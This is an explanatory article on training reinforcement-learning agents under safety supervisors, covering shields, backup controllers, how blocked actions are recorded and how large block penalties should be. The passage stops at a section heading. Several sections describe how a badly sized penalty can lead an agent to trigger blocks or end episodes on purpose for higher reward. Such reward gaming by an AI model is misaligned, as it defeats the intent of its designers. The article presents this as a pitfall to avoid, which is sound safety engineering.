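# Penalising and retraining a learning agent online after a safety supervisor blocks its actions

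## What happens when a supervisor blocks a learning agent's action?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Where errors can hurt someone or break something, engineers often place a supervisor between the agent and its environment. The supervisor checks each action the agent proposes. If an action fails the check, the supervisor blocks it and a safe action goes to the environment instead. The learning algorithm can then train on the event, often penalising the blocked proposal, so that the agent makes fewer such proposals. The supervisor may be a verified controller, a filter computed from a model of the environment (a "shield"), a person, or a classifier trained on a person's decisions.

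### Learning from reward

At each time step, the agent receives the state (a description of the situation, such as a robot's position and speed) and chooses an action. The environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that scores the step. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts it to collect as much reward as possible over time.

Later rewards usually count for less. The agent tries to maximise the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead, and the agent would weigh a crash five seconds away at roughly 8% of its full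 penalty.

Many algorithms estimate an action value, Q(s, a): the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q-learning, the classic method, corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and η is a small step size. The bracket is the new estimate of the action's value, based on this step, minus the old estimate. A large negative reward therefore lowers the estimated value of that action in that state, and a policy that picks high-valued actions will pick it less often.

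Algorithms also differ in whose actions they can learn from. On-policy methods need experience from the agent's current policy, while off-policy methods can improve one policy with data from another. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists human demonstrators and conventional controllers among the possible sources of that data. Off-policy algorithms commonly store past experience in a replay pool and sample from it for their updates. The distinction matters after a block because the environment received the supervisor's action instead of the one the agent proposed.

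The choice affects safety even without a supervisor. In a textbook grid task, the quickest route runs along a cliff edge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Q-learning finds this route because the maximum in its update assumes perfect moves from the next step on, and the agent keeps falling off while it learns. SARSA, a related on-policy method, values the policy the agent actually follows, including its random moves, and settles on a path further from the edge.

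Those random moves are deliberate, because an agent that never tries anything new cannot discover better actions. A common method is to pick a random action with some small probability. At a probability of 0.1 and ten decisions a second, the agent takes about one random action every second. On a physical machine, such an action may cause a collision. Plaut (2025) points out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that optimism about untried actions, a standard approach to exploration, assumes that later gains can offset early mistakes, which is false when the damage is permanent. The danger also doesn't end once the agent has become good at its task. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in a grid world containing lava, where an agent without a supervisor reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training.

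### One block, step by step

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) studies a small disc-shaped rover that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. Supervising the rover requires a backup controller, which is a simple controller trusted to keep the system safe. In an emergency, the rover's backup controller brakes as hard as it can.

A vehicle with speed v and maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and a maximum deceleration of 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.64/3.2 = 0.2 m to stop from top speed and 0.05 m from half that speed. Phan and colleagues add a safety margin of 0.2 m and another 0.01 m for obstacles that might protrude between two sensor beams. The rover is therefore in a recoverable state if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away at top speed, or 0.26 m away at half speed.

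The recoverable states form a set in which every state is safe and the backup controller's next action always leads to another state in the set. A better backup controller makes this set larger. An action is unrecoverable if it would take the system out of the set within one time step.

Suppose the rover is 0.45 m from a wall and driving straight at it at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, and the agent proposes to hold that speed. The supervisor simulates one 0.1 s control step and finds that the rover would end 0.37 m from the wall. The supervisor blocks the action because the rover would then need 0.41 m to stop safely.

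No crash was imminent, since even from 0.37 m, full braking would have stopped the rover 0.17 m short of the wall, though inside the safety margin. The supervisor intervenes early because waiting for a visible emergency would leave the backup controller too little room. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a less obvious example, in which a water tank holds 100 litres, the inflow may reach 2 litres a second, and a valve must stay open for three seconds once opened. The supervisor forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, even though the tank still has room.

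In the rover example, the backup controller brakes. After 0.1 s the rover is moving at 0.64 m/s and is 0.378 m from the wall. At this lower speed it needs only 0.338 m to stop, so the state is still recoverable.

The system usually records each step as a learning tuple of state, action, next state and reward. After a block, the recorded action could be either "hold speed", which the agent proposed, or "brake", which the supervisor substituted. The next state and reward that the sensors report result from braking. The designer must decide which action to record and whether to add a block penalty, a negative reward for proposing the blocked action.

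Finally, the learning algorithm uses the tuple to update the agent. If the tuple contains "hold speed" and a penalty, the algorithm lowers the value of holding speed at that distance from a wall, and the agent becomes less likely to propose it. If the tuple contains "brake", the algorithm learns the value of braking but nothing directly about holding speed. Phan and colleagues chose the penalty, and their architecture retrains the agent while the backup controller drives.

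In the same work, the agent also doses insulin for simulated patients with diabetes. The backup controller cannot undo a dose and can only switch off the pump. A state therefore counts as recoverable only if the patient's blood glucose will stay above 4 mmol/L with no further insulin, and the supervisor must block an overdose before the agent gives it.

### Replace, project or mask

The rover's supervisor replaced the agent's action with a fixed emergency manoeuvre. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classes this as action replacement, the most common approach among the 47 works it surveys. The replacement can come from a backup controller, a random choice among the actions that pass the check, or a person. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit a ranked list of actions and the supervisor execute the first safe one.

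In action projection, the supervisor replaces the proposed action with the nearest safe one. For the rover at 0.45 m, holding speed means zero deceleration, and the gentlest braking that keeps the next state recoverable is about 0.76 m/s², less than half of full braking. The rover slows but keeps more of its progress towards the target. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, and a task with a handful of distinct moves may not have a sensible one.

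With action masking, the supervisor works out which actions are safe in the current state before the agent chooses, and lets it choose only among those, here any deceleration between 0.76 and 1.6 m/s². The agent never proposes an unsafe action, so strictly speaking nothing is blocked and there is no rejected proposal to penalise. Masking takes more computation than replacing an action. To replace an action, the supervisor has to check that action and find one safe alternative, but a useful mask requires most of the safe set at every step. Krasowski and colleagues consider a backup controller the only feasible option when time is short or the situation is complex.

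The three methods also give the agent different experience. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so the agent tries borderline actions far more often than its own policy would. Replacement by a backup controller repeats the same emergency action many times, while random replacement spreads the agent's experience evenly over the safe actions. Masking keeps the agent's exploration method but limits it to a smaller set of actions.

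### How engineers build the check

A supervisor with a safety guarantee must never accept an unsafe action, though it may reject safe ones. It is called permissive if it rejects few safe actions. Most of the engineering effort goes into making the supervisor permissive without giving up the guarantee.

For environments with a finite number of states, one family of tools comes from model checking, the automated verification of a system against a formal specification. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid of city blocks, where wind can push the drone off course. The algorithm starts with a list of crash states and works backwards. It adds every state from which the wind could force the drone into a listed state whatever the drone does, and repeats this until the list stops growing. The supervisor then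 allows any action that cannot lead to a listed state. If that rules out too much, a probabilistic version allows an action when the probability of crashing within a set number of steps is below some threshold, assuming the drone flies as safely as it can after that action.

Reachability analysis does the same for continuous quantities such as speed and position. It computes a score for each state that shows whether the system can still avoid failure, along with a policy for avoiding it as well as possible. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a common design that switches to this policy when the score reaches the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable failure. The computation in the classic method grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues report that it becomes infeasible beyond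 about four.

With a barrier function, the supervisor doesn't have to map the whole space during operation. The engineer supplies a function that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the supervisor limits how fast its value may fall, tightening the limit as the value nears zero. For the rover, one might try the actual clearance minus the required clearance. Finding a valid function for a complicated system is hard, particularly when obstacles move. With predictive control, the supervisor instead searches at each step for a short sequence of actions that starts with one close to the agent's proposal and ends in a state known to be safe. If the search fails, the supervisor continues with the plan from the previous step. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), the engineer therefore doesn't have to construct a large safe set in advance.

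All of these depend on a model of the environment, and Könighofer and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only relative to that model. If the model omits something relevant to safety, the supervisor cannot protect against it. A person can watch the agent and veto its actions without a formal model, as people have done with agents learning Atari video games, but this provides no mathematical guarantee.

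### Two different aims

People may want a supervisor to prevent harm while the agent learns, or to help produce an agent that no longer proposes harmful actions. Blocking alone serves only the first goal. If a rover's supervisor never fails, the rover will never hit the wall, even if the agent keeps proposing to hit it.

The agent may well keep proposing the blocked action. If the system credits "hold speed" with the reward that braking earned, training does not discourage the agent from holding speed. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that under such a scheme the agent "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions", and that the shield must stay on after training. They also keep it on when blocked actions are penalised, because the penalty does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions. Phan and colleagues trained pendulum-balancing agents only on the replacement actions,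 and all 1,000 test runs ended with the agent proposing an unrecoverable action.

The second aim can also be achieved without the first. An agent trained with penalties but no supervisor has to cause the harm before it can be penalised for it.

The value of the second aim depends on what happens after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may grow dependent on its supervisor and perform poorly without it, but says this is not a problem if the supervisor remains in use. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the same supervisor works in training and in deployment, so that the agent learns strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions. Fewer blocks are useful even when the supervisor stays, because a rover that keeps triggering its emergency brake makes slow progress towards its target. If the supervisor will be removed, or may sometimes miss a dangerous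 action, the agent's own proposals matter most.

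## What should the training data record after a block?

A learning tuple that pairs the rover's blocked proposal, "hold speed", with the sensor readings that followed braking misrepresents the physical effect of holding speed. It may still be good training data, because as long as the supervisor stays on, proposing "hold speed" in that position makes the rover slow down.

### Five options

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways of recording a block. Phan and colleagues use a fifth, in which the training episode (one run of the task from a starting state) ends at the block.

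| Option | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Proposed | As received |
| Penalty | Proposed | As received, minus a block penalty |
| Safe action | Executed | As received |
| Both | One tuple for each action | Penalised for the proposed action, as received for the executed one |
| Ending the episode | Proposed | Low or negative, with no later rewards |

The four options of Krasowski and colleagues all record the real next state, the one that followed the executed action. When Phan and colleagues retrain an agent already in service, they instead simulate the state that the proposed action would have led to. This matches the proposed action with its own physical result, but it requires a model good enough to predict that result. After a block that ends the episode, the backup controller still brings the system to safety, but the algorithm doesn't train on those last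 steps.

Of the general-purpose replacement and projection methods surveyed by Krasowski and colleagues, six add a penalty, five use naive tuples and two record the safe action.

In the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent always updates the executed action with the reward it received. For the blocked action, the designer may assign either a punishment or the same reward that the executed action earned. One block thus produces two updates. If the agent submits a ranked list of three actions and the supervisor rejects them all, the agent makes four updates.

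### A state with two actions

A small example shows what the agent learns from each option. Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, "go" and "brake". The supervisor always blocks "go" and brakes instead. Braking earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that brakes forever collects a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

With naive tuples, both actions earn 1 and lead to the same state, so Q-learning gives both a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the agent breaks ties at random, it will propose "go" half of the time for as long as it runs. This loses it no reward because the supervisor replaces every "go" with the right action.

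The indifference depends on how good the replacement action is. If there is a third action, "brake gently", which the supervisor allows and which earns 2 per step, braking gently forever is worth 20. Proposing "go" once and then braking gently is worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, because the first step is a hard stop, so the agent learns to prefer gentle braking without any penalty. The replacement action therefore discourages blocked proposals by itself only if it is worse than the best safe action.

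With safe-action tuples, in the original two-action case, the algorithm updates only "brake", so "go" keeps its starting value. If that value is 0, the agent ends up preferring "brake", which looks like successful learning but depends on the starting value. If it is 20, the Q-learning update for "brake" uses the larger of the two action values and converges to 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. The agent then proposes "go" forever, and the arbitrary value of "go", which never reached the environment, also inflates the value of "brake". Any starting value above 10 has this effect. In a neural network, the estimate for an unrecorded action comes from extrapolation, so the designer can't just set it to a low number.

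A block penalty p gives "go" the value 1 − p + 0.9 × 10 = 10 − p, which is p below the value of "brake". In exact arithmetic any positive penalty breaks the tie, but in practice the size of the penalty matters because of estimation errors. Recording both actions leads to the same two values sooner, because each block also updates "brake".

If the episode ends at the block with a reward of 0, "go" is worth 0 and "brake" is worth 10. The agent loses all future reward, which acts as a penalty of 10 without anyone having to choose its size. This works only if the expected future reward is positive. In a task that gives the agent a reward of −1 for every step to make it hurry, braking forever is worth −10 and an early end with a reward of 0 is the best outcome available, so the agent would learn to get itself blocked. In such a task, the final reward must be lower than −10 to discourage blocked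 actions.

### On-policy and off-policy algorithms

Real agents use approximate values, and the way an algorithm computes its updates restricts the choice of tuple.

On-policy algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) make recorded actions more probable if they turned out better than expected in that state, and less probable if they turned out worse. The calculation assumes that the policy itself chose the recorded actions. If the policy would brake once in a hundred visits to a state but is recorded as braking every time, the update uses the wrong frequencies.

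The updates also do little to make braking more likely in a state where the supervisor intervenes on every visit. The expected result for that state settles at what braking earns, so braking never does better than expected. Naive and penalty tuples avoid the mismatch because they contain the agent's own proposals. The penalty also makes a blocked proposal worse than an allowed one, and the algorithm can learn from that difference once the agent sometimes proposes a safe action.

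Off-policy algorithms can validly learn from safe-action tuples. Krasowski and colleagues cite as an advantage that these tuples pair the reward with the action that produced it. But using them does not settle what the agent will propose. The two-action example used Q-learning, an off-policy method, and safe-action tuples still left the value of "go" to chance.

Action masking mostly removes the choice of what to record, since the naive and safe-action tuples are identical when the agent chooses from a short list of safe actions. In the continuous version that Krasowski and colleagues tested, the supervisor maps the agent's whole range of outputs into the safe range, which changes every action, including safe ones. They advise against recording the transformed action in this version because it makes the learning inconsistent.

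### Training on replacements or on penalised proposals

Phan and colleagues compared two of these approaches on an inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to a motorised cart. The agent sets the motor voltage and must keep the pole within 15 degrees of upright, the cart within a metre of the centre, and the cart's speed below 1 m/s. The backup controller is a simple formula that steers the system back towards upright. A state is recoverable if the formula, starting from that state, provably keeps the system within all three limits.

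After a block, one group of agents trained on the backup controller's replacement action, and the episode continued. The other group trained on the blocked proposal, and the episode ended. Both groups included an agent trained with DDPG, an off-policy method, and one trained with TRPO, an on-policy method. All agents trained for one million time steps. Phan and colleagues then ran each agent without a supervisor from the same 1,000 random starting states, for up to 500 steps per run. They stopped a run as soon as the agent proposed an unrecoverable action.

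The agents trained on replacement actions failed in every run, after about 15 steps on average, while those trained on their own penalised proposals never proposed an unrecoverable action. With TRPO, the average return was 113 for agents trained on replacements and 4,604 for those trained on proposals. With DDPG, the averages were 62 and 4,596. To test whether the agents failed because the backup controller's actions varied too little, Phan and colleagues repeated the experiment with random recoverable replacements, and those agents also failed in every run.

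The returns overstate the difference. Stopping at the first unrecoverable proposal matches how the successful agents trained, whereas the other agents trained in a filtered environment, where the supervisor rescued them and the episode continued. With a supervisor, they might have balanced the pole for all 500 steps. The returns therefore measure how long an agent lasts without a supervisor. The count of failed runs is better evidence about the proposals themselves, although it does not distinguish an agent that errs once from one that errs at every step.

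The experiment also changed several things at once. The successful agents trained on a different action, received a different reward for it and had their episodes cut short. Phan and colleagues call the treatment a penalty, but the pendulum's reward function gives a block 0 rather than a negative number. Other steps earn up to 10. A successful agent averaged about 9.2 a step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the future rewards in a long episode would be worth roughly 900. Losing those rewards probably taught the agents to avoid blocks. No group trained on naive tuples, or on penalties without an early end, so the comparison cannot show which change was necessary.

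It does show that using an off-policy algorithm doesn't prevent this failure. DDPG is off-policy, so it can validly learn from the backup controller's actions, yet it failed as completely as TRPO.

### A benchmark of the tuples

Krasowski and colleagues tested the four tuples separately on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that must hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane, so it has six state variables and two control inputs. They trained agents with three off-policy algorithms (TD3, SAC and DQN) and two versions of PPO, one for continuous and one for discrete actions. They ran each combination with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

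The table gives results for the trained quadrotor agents when a random safe action replaced each blocked one. The first number is the mean reward, where closer to zero is better, and the number in brackets is the share of steps on which the supervisor still intervened.

| Algorithm | Naive | Penalty | Safe action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.43 (86%) | −0.36 (41%) |
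| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.38 (32%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.16 (5%) |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.07 (1%) | −0.07 (0%) |

The penalty does best on average across all five algorithms, and Krasowski and colleagues recommend it where possible. Its lead comes almost entirely from PPO. Training on safe-action tuples made both PPO agents perform very badly, and their supervisors were still overriding more than 80% of actions after training. For the three off-policy algorithms, the four options average between −0.13 and −0.15, which is too close to favour any of them.

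The penalty reduces interventions more clearly than it improves reward, particularly when a backup controller supplies the replacement action, as it does for the rover. With a backup controller, the penalty reduced interventions from 27% to 8% of steps for continuous PPO, from 41% to 1% for discrete PPO and from 17% to 4% for SAC, compared with naive tuples. TD3 stayed at 5%. Continuous PPO earned slightly less reward with the penalty (−0.31 against −0.27), but this difference is small relative to the variation of about 0.11 in both results.

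The results changed slightly with projection. Safe-action tuples did slightly better than naive ones for TD3 (−0.21 against −0.25), SAC (−0.19 against −0.20) and DQN (−0.06 against −0.09), and again much worse for PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that projection alters an action less than replacement does, so the recorded action is more likely to be one the policy could have chosen. The pendulum task was too easy to show differences between most of the options. The two clear failures on it were PPO agents that combined projection with safe-action tuples, and in the worse case the supervisor intervened on 76% of steps.

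These are small tasks, and Krasowski and colleagues warn that a penalty could fail elsewhere. Alshiekh and colleagues found evidence against penalties in a 15 × 9 grid world, where a robot must visit two regions in order while another agent circles the centre. Only the robot that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties found the best route. Robots that received penalties, or that proposed one action at a time, settled on worse routes.

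A penalty on blocked actions should not make a worse route optimal, because the robot can always propose the safe replacement itself and avoid the penalty. The penalised robots had probably not finished learning, or had explored less. That is still a drawback if training time is limited, but it doesn't show that penalties teach the wrong behaviour.

### Which action should the critic learn about?

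TD3, SAC and DDPG each train an actor, a network that outputs actions, alongside a critic, a network that estimates action values. The actor learns by shifting its output toward actions the critic rates higher. Sources disagree about which action to train the critic on after a block. Alshiekh and colleagues update on the executed action and let the designer decide how to treat the proposed one. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, recommends training the critic on the executed action. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the proposed one.

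Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, provide a way to reconcile these positions. They compare two places where a designer can put the supervisor:

- **In the environment.** The critic estimates the value of proposing an action, given that the supervisor may change it. The data contain proposed actions, and the actor looks for the proposal with the highest value. The learning algorithm itself needs no modification.
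- **In the policy.** The supervisor acts as the last layer of the actor. The critic estimates the value of executed actions, and the data contain executed actions. To improve the actor, the algorithm must calculate how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs have the same optimal values under mild assumptions, so either record is sound if the actor and the critic refer to the same action. Problems arise when the critic learns from executed actions but the actor uses the critic's values for raw proposals. The critic then has to estimate values for actions it has never trained on, such as "go" in the two-action example, whose value is arbitrary. Kushwaha and Biron describe this combination of critic and actor as common.

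*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes the same gap in a critic that scores safety instead of task reward. The critic's replay pool holds actions from a cautious policy that may never grasp the bag in front of the robot. The pool therefore has few examples of dragging the bag along a table, the sort of action the critic must score once the robot is at work.

Both consistent designs have a weakness that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. For the rover at 0.45 m, projection raises every proposed deceleration below 0.76 m/s² to 0.76. Proposals of 0, 0.3 and 0.7 produce the same movement and the same reward, so the data do not show that 0.7 was nearly acceptable and 0 was far off. With the supervisor in the environment, the critic's estimates become flat across this range, so the actor has no slope to follow. With the supervisor in the policy, a small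 change to the proposal does not change the executed action, so the calculated improvement is zero.

In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, aliasing did more damage when the supervisor was part of the policy than when it was part of the environment. With the supervisor in the environment, the critic is a smooth function and picks up some slope from neighbouring safe actions, but with the supervisor in the policy, the slope is exactly zero. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions, which makes 0.7 better than 0 again. After they added suitable corrections to both designs, the one with the supervisor in the policy matched or outperformed the other across a range of environments.

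A smooth critic is not always enough. Kushwaha and Biron trained SAC agents to balance a pole on a cart, using naive tuples and treating the supervisor as part of the environment. Four of the 10 runs never learned the task, with returns between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. In one stalled run, the supervisor mapped 55% of the action range onto a single action, and the critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range. In a successful run, they varied by 1.14. When Kushwaha and Biron added a penalty on the size of the correction, all four stalled runs recovered, with returns between 134 and 137.

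They also tried the penalty with a critic trained on executed actions, and one of the 10 runs still stalled. A single run is weak evidence that this critic is worse, but there is clearer evidence that it needs more computation. To estimate a tuple's value, the critic needs the next action, and if it uses only executed actions, the supervisor must first check that action too. This made training about six times slower.

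*SAFTER* (2026) implements the policy design in full despite this drawback. Its replay pool stores executed actions, the same filter corrects the next action before the critic evaluates it, and the actor's updates pass through the filter. Bista's advice holds for an algorithm built like this. If the algorithm leaves out any of those steps, the critic and the actor no longer refer to the same action.

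Executed actions are also the right record if the actor imitates them instead of searching for the highest-valued action. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) uses this approach, on the grounds that aliasing leads ordinary actor-critic methods to overvalue unsafe proposals that the supervisor has corrected. The policy learns to reproduce the executed actions, with more weight on those that did better than expected and on steps where the supervisor intervened. In the two-action example, such an agent would copy "brake" without using the value of "go".

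An agent trained by imitation can only be as good as the actions it copies. Phan and colleagues considered training their agents to copy the backup controller but decided against it, because this might have reduced the agents' performance. The risk is greatest when the replacement actions are crude emergency manoeuvres, and smaller when projection keeps them close to the actions the agent proposed.

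The choice of what to record often depends on the type of supervisor. Passing updates through the supervisor requires its output to change smoothly with the proposed action, and checking every next action requires it to respond quickly and as often as the algorithm needs. A projection computed from a mathematical model can meet both requirements, but a person with a stop button meets neither. A backup controller that always brakes at full force fails the first, because its output is the same for every blocked proposal. In those cases it is simpler to record the proposed action with a penalty. For an on-policy algorithm, this is also the better choice with any supervisor that replaces or projects actions.

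## How large should the penalty be, and what form should it take?

In the two-action example, any positive penalty was enough to make "brake" better than "go". Phan and colleagues, by contrast, give the rover a reward of −20,000 for a block, while the reward for an ordinary step inside its starting area is about −142 at worst. The main difference is that a block ends the episode in the rover's training but not in the example.

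### Five formulas

In the table, r is the reward for the executed action, a is the proposed action, and ã is the executed action. The double bars stand for the distance between two actions.

| Form | Reward recorded after a block |
|---|---|
| Constant | r − p |
| Squared correction | r − α‖a − ã‖² |
| Replaced reward | −p |
| Penalty with termination | −p, and no later rewards |
| Lagrange multiplier | r − λ, where training adjusts λ |

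A constant penalty needs no measure of distance, so it works with any supervisor. Krasowski and colleagues used one in their benchmark. However, it penalises all blocked proposals in a given state equally, so it does not resolve action aliasing.

Penalties based on the size of the correction avoid this drawback. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig) got its best results with the squared size. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the unsquared size, and *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) uses a bounded version, exp(−correction²/σ²) − 1, which never falls below −1.

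These choices treat near misses differently. Take the rover at 0.45 m from the wall again, where the gentlest safe deceleration is 0.76 m/s². With projection, all weights set to 1 and σ set to 0.25, the penalties are:

| Proposed deceleration (m/s²) | Constant | Distance | Squared | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

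The squared penalty almost vanishes close to the limit, so an agent can settle just on the wrong side of it with very little penalty. A penalty equal to the plain distance pushes the agent back equally hard everywhere. The bounded penalty cannot outweigh the other rewards, but it is almost the same at 0.3 as at 0, so an agent far from the limit learns little about which way to move. The humanoid method also adds a penalty that keeps growing the further the proposed action violates the filter's conditions. A third term applies when no action meets all the conditions and the filter has to relax them.

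Correction penalties work better with projection than with a backup controller. If the rover's supervisor always brakes at 1.6 m/s², it corrects a proposal of 0.75 m/s² by 0.85 m/s², even though the proposal was almost acceptable. The penalty then pushes the agent towards full braking instead of the gentlest safe braking.

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a term to the policy's training objective that favours outputs close to the filtered action. Because this term is not part of the reward, giving it a large weight does not directly distort the value estimates. The method passes updates through the filter, so it cannot use a backup controller that always brakes at full force.

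### When the episode continues

Suppose the supervisor replaces a with ã, and the agent could have proposed ã itself. Both proposals lead to the same next state s′, and with a constant penalty their values are:

- **Blocked proposal:** r − p + γV(s′)
- **Safe proposal:** r + γV(s′)

V(s′) is the expected return from s′ onwards. The two values differ by exactly p for any task and discount factor, so in exact learning any positive penalty is enough. The agent may not need a penalty at all to perform well while the supervisor is in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can still learn an optimal safe policy when its actions are filtered during training.

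Replacing the reward requires a more careful choice of value. If the replacement action earns −10 but the system records −3, the block improves the agent's score. The recorded reward must therefore be lower than the one the replacement action earned.

The argument also fails if the agent cannot propose the replacement action. In the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, the backup controller can output any value in a range, while some agents choose from a short list that may not contain that value. Suppose the backup controller's action earns a reward of 1 per step and the agent's own best safe action earns 0.5. The agent then gains 0.5 from every block, so a constant penalty must exceed 0.5 to stop it from triggering blocks.

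### When nothing blocks the harmful action

Without a supervisor, the penalty falls on the harm itself and must outweigh everything the agent could gain on the way there. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how large it has to be. They assume that ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, that an unsafe action leads to harm within H steps, and that after the harm the agent receives −C on every step forever. At best, the unsafe action earns r_max for H steps before the penalties start, which gives a total of

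[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ] / (1 − γ)

An agent that stays safe collects at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and harm after 10 steps, the penalty C must exceed 0.106 per step. This is equivalent to a single penalty of 10.6 at the moment of harm. If the harm occurs after 100 steps, the single penalty must exceed 173.

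Subtracting 1 from every ordinary reward raises the 10-step minimum from 10.6 to 111. The subtraction does not change the agent's choices in the task itself, but each safe step may now bring a negative reward, and causing harm stops those negative rewards.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that a finite penalty is always enough if the system is deterministic and the time between losing control and failing has an upper limit. A larger penalty doesn't change which safe behaviour is best. However, the required penalty can grow exponentially with the delay before failure. In one of their examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but gains 1 point per unit of time while falling off. With the settings they plot, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and, by their formula,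 295 if it lasts five.

The minimum penalty also depends on the ordinary reward. Massiani and colleagues simulate a satellite that should hold a certain distance from a planet. If it earns 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty for crashing or drifting away is enough. Adding a seemingly helpful reward for being near the target at any speed raises the minimum to 111, because the satellite can collect that reward even when failure is inevitable. Subtracting reward for high speed and thruster use raises the minimum to 136, because staying safe from some states then earns less than failing quickly.

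Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the earlier of two linked failures, which is what a block penalty does. The agent receives this penalty on the same step as its mistake, so discounting does not shrink it as it would shrink the penalty for a later crash.

### When a block ends the episode

When a block ends the episode and the expected future reward is negative, too small a penalty makes getting blocked more rewarding than continuing, as in the task that gave the agent a reward of −1 for every step.

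Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, show the same effect with unsafe states that end the episode. In a chain of four states, the agent pays 1 per step. The unsafe end is one step away and the safe goal is two steps away, so the agent heads for the unsafe end unless the penalty there exceeds 2. For tasks of this kind without discounting, they prove that the reward at unsafe ends must be lower than

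(R_min − R_max) × D/C

or than R_min, if that is lower still. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards. D is the longest time, on average, that any policy which eventually finishes takes to do so. C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of a safe ending. It equals 1 in a deterministic task with a reachable safe goal and approaches 0 as chance takes over, so the required penalty rises with randomness.

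The rover's reward has the risky structure. Each ordinary step earns −1 − 20d, where d is the distance to the target in metres, and reaching the target earns 10,000. The rover starts at a random point in a 10 m by 10 m square centred on the target, so it starts at most 7.07 m away, where a step earns −142.4.

An agent that stays in that corner forever collects a return of −142.4/(1 − γ), or about −14,200 with a discount factor of 0.99. A block at −20,000 is worse, so the agent gains nothing by triggering one. With a discount factor of 0.995, staying would be worth about −28,500 and a block would be the better outcome. The break-even point is about 0.993. Phan and colleagues do not report which discount factor they used, so their penalty's safety margin is unknown. The 500-step limit on episodes hardly changes this comparison.

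If nothing keeps the rover inside the square, its worst behaviour is to drive directly away from the target at full speed. Over 500 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99, this gives a return of about −29,000, so an agent behaving this way would gain by triggering a supervisor block.

A competent agent has much less reason to trigger a block deliberately. Driving straight from the corner to the target takes about 89 steps and gives a return of roughly −1,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, including the final reward of 10,000. A penalty of 500 would therefore make an immediate block better than a perfect run. A penalty of 2,000 would deter an agent that already drives well, but not one that has yet to learn how to reach the target. A penalty of 20,000 makes more sense as protection early in training than as a requirement of the finished policy.

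### Eight penalty settings on a simulated drone

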